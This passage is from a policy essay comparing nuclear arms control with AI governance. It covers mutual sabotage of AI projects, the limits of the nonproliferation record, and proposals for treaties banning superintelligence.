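Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this already describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that countries make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections.

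The resemblance to mutual assured destruction is weaker than the name suggests. In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas here it threatens to stop an AI project before the project has done any harm. A closer precedent is the advice of some American generals to use force against the Soviet nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. Most of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable are also missing.

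| What helped stabilise nuclear deterrence | The superpowers by the 1970s | Rival AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Each side could see what the other had | Satellites counted silos and submarines | Satellites can find data centres, but not show what a model can do |
| Both knew what would trigger a response | A nuclear attack | No agreed point at which progress becomes a bid for dominance |
| Enough weapons would survive to respond | Submarines at sea | The means of sabotage would probably survive, but so might the project |
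| Neither side expected to win | Each could destroy the other | The argument assumes that one side could win |

The lack of a clear trigger for a response seems especially serious. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the main danger to come from AI systems that carry out AI research with little human help. AI already does part of that research, and its share grows a little with each improvement. A government would have to decide when ordinary commercial progress had become a reason to attack, probably with incomplete intelligence. If it waited too long, the attack would fail, so the government would have a reason to act on doubtful evidence. Launch on warning has the same weakness, although with AI the government might have weeks to check the evidence.

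Some uncertainty about what would trigger a response can also help deterrence. The Reagan administration deliberately kept Soviet planners guessing about whether it would launch on warning, and a company or government that does not know which actions would trigger a response may stay well short of them. But this works only if the company or government seriously considers slowing down. AI companies improve their models because customers pay for them, so there may never be a single decision to race to build superintelligence that a threat could prevent.

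Weapons that would survive a nuclear attack help deter it, but an attack meant to stop a dangerous AI project fails if any site that could finish the project survives. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines and an enemy has a 90% chance of sinking each one. If those chances are independent, at least one submarine survives 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), and one is enough to destroy many cities. Now suppose a country has ten data centres, any of which could finish a dangerous model, and saboteurs have a 90% chance of disabling each one. Under the same assumption, they would disable all ten only 35% of the time.

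The sabotage would look more promising if the training run needed all ten sites at once, because disabling any one of them would interrupt it. But developers save copies of a model during training, so they could move the latest copy and continue elsewhere. The value of the attack would then depend on how long it delayed training.

Sabotage of nuclear programmes has had mixed results. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009. Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, showed that Saddam Hussein put much more effort into a secret programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A country that expected attacks on its data centres would have a similar reason to hide or bury them, which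 would make its progress even harder to see.

The assumption that one side could win is also doubtful. A country that fell behind in AI would still have its nuclear weapons, and a superintelligent rival could not safely attack it without first being able to locate its submarines or disable its missiles. AI may make that possible, but nobody knows how soon. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. A government that believes second place means permanent defeat may decide that bombing a nuclear power's data centres is the safer choice. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), also doubted that threats of such attacks would provide stable deterrence.

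Supporters can reply that sabotage does not have to be perfect. If each attack seems likely to delay a rival by six months, both sides might prefer an agreement to a long campaign of mutual attacks. That is plausible, and countries will probably spy on and perhaps disrupt each other's AI projects whatever anyone recommends. But this makes mutual sabotage only a possible reason to negotiate, not a stable substitute for negotiation. It also does little about accidents, because a threat against a government cannot deter an AI agent that its own developers have failed to control.

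### A record that looks better than it was

Even the nuclear system that people want to imitate often worked badly. Panda and LaRoche think people usually credit institutions with results that had other causes and may not last. In the usual account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear states to nine, while hotlines, treaties and careful deterrence prevented war for 81 years.

In their account, countries gave up the bomb mostly because of superpower pressure, the cost or changes in their own politics. Switzerland dropped its programme because it was expensive, and Argentina and Brazil turned to cooperation after they became democracies. Libya gave in to years of American and British pressure, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. The system could do almost nothing to stop a government that was determined to get a bomb and could withstand the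 pressure. Two of the five recognised nuclear powers, China and France, did not join the treaty until 1992.

Panda and LaRoche are right that the treaty gets too much credit, but two parts of their argument are weaker. The strike on Iraq is a poor example of force succeeding, because the larger secret programme came after it. The claim that the system could not stop determined states is circular if a state counts as determined only when nobody stopped it. South Korea and Taiwan looked fairly determined until the United States threatened to withdraw its support.

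They also emphasise the role of luck in avoiding nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the United States sent fighters carrying nuclear weapons to escort it home. Meanwhile, American planners were preparing to invade Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons were already there. Like the false alarms, these episodes show that the safeguards came under severe strain, but they do not show how likely war was.

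If superpower pressure was a major reason nuclear weapons did not spread further, the same approach will be hard to apply to AI. South Korea depended on the United States, which could therefore press it to give up its nuclear weapons programme. The leading developers of AI are in the United States and China, and no stronger country can press either of them. They would have to restrain themselves and each other, which is closer to the missile treaties than to non-proliferation.

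They would also have to do it without a shock like Hiroshima. Panda and LaRoche argue that the bombings turned fear into political action, while the risks of AI still seem abstract to most people. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed Washington, but they were far from everyday life and caused no large-scale damage. Panda and LaRoche think waiting for something worse would be too dangerous. Even a shock might not be enough, since the 1946 plan came only months after Hiroshima and still failed.

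In a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. This makes sense because companies own the technology. The new incident channel between the American and Chinese governments can work only if companies in both countries tell their governments about incidents. Domestic rules would also give inspectors and engineers practice before a treaty depends on their work. But a country that restrains its companies when others do not may fall behind.

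Neither author wants to discard the nuclear record. Panda thinks it offers useful guidance in some areas, including verification, and Hatz found that much of the research using the analogy does not depend on the two technologies being closely alike.

### The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Some people accept nearly all of these differences and conclude that AI needs stricter rules than nuclear weapons ever had. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible.

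The argument for a treaty starts from the claim that nobody knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people. If so, winning the race to build one would be as bad as losing it, and each government would have a selfish reason to stay out as long as it could be sure that others did too. Governments never had that reason to give up nuclear weapons, because a country could keep a bomb safely for decades and gain security or status from it. A complete ban is also usually easier to check than a limit, as it was for the missiles covered by the INF Treaty.

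A treaty against superintelligence has to prohibit the steps that lead to it, because by the time inspectors found a superintelligence, it would be too late to enforce the ban. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitored those between 10^22 and 10^24. Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities, and the treaty would restrict research that makes AI training more efficient.

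These terms address several weaknesses of looser limits. A low threshold leaves a margin for better algorithms, and restricting research makes that margin shrink more slowly. But 10^24 FLOP is only a tenth of the European Union's threshold, so the treaty would stop companies from training models like those they already sell. Sixteen chips fit in two ordinary servers, so inspectors could no longer leave most of the computer industry alone. Restricting research would also mean policing ideas, which is closer to Szilard's campaign for secrecy than to counting uranium.

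The biological weapons ban is a worrying precedent for people who want to prohibit superintelligence. The world survived the Soviet Union's violations, but supporters of a superintelligence ban believe that one successful violation could be fatal. They can answer that the Soviet government expected to gain from its secret weapons, whereas a government that understood the danger of superintelligence would not want to build it. This answer holds only if rival governments both believe the danger is real. A government that expected to keep control of a superintelligence would see a ban as a chance to get ahead while its rival complied.

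In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) points out that the United States and China cannot yet agree on what AI's most serious risks are, let alone how to manage them. Singer thinks that full treaties may be too ambitious for now, but that doing nothing would be worse, since a dangerous model could come from either San Francisco or Hangzhou. However, an agreement limited to today's common ground could commit both countries to rules that the technology soon makes obsolete.

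Altman and Brockman's proposal is a possible compromise, because developers could raise its limits as safety methods improve. Going past the first limit would depend on monitoring the models, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found this harder as they become more capable. A prohibition is clearer at the start, but a moving limit gives companies a reason to invest in the research that would let them continue. Both require someone outside the companies who can refuse permission.
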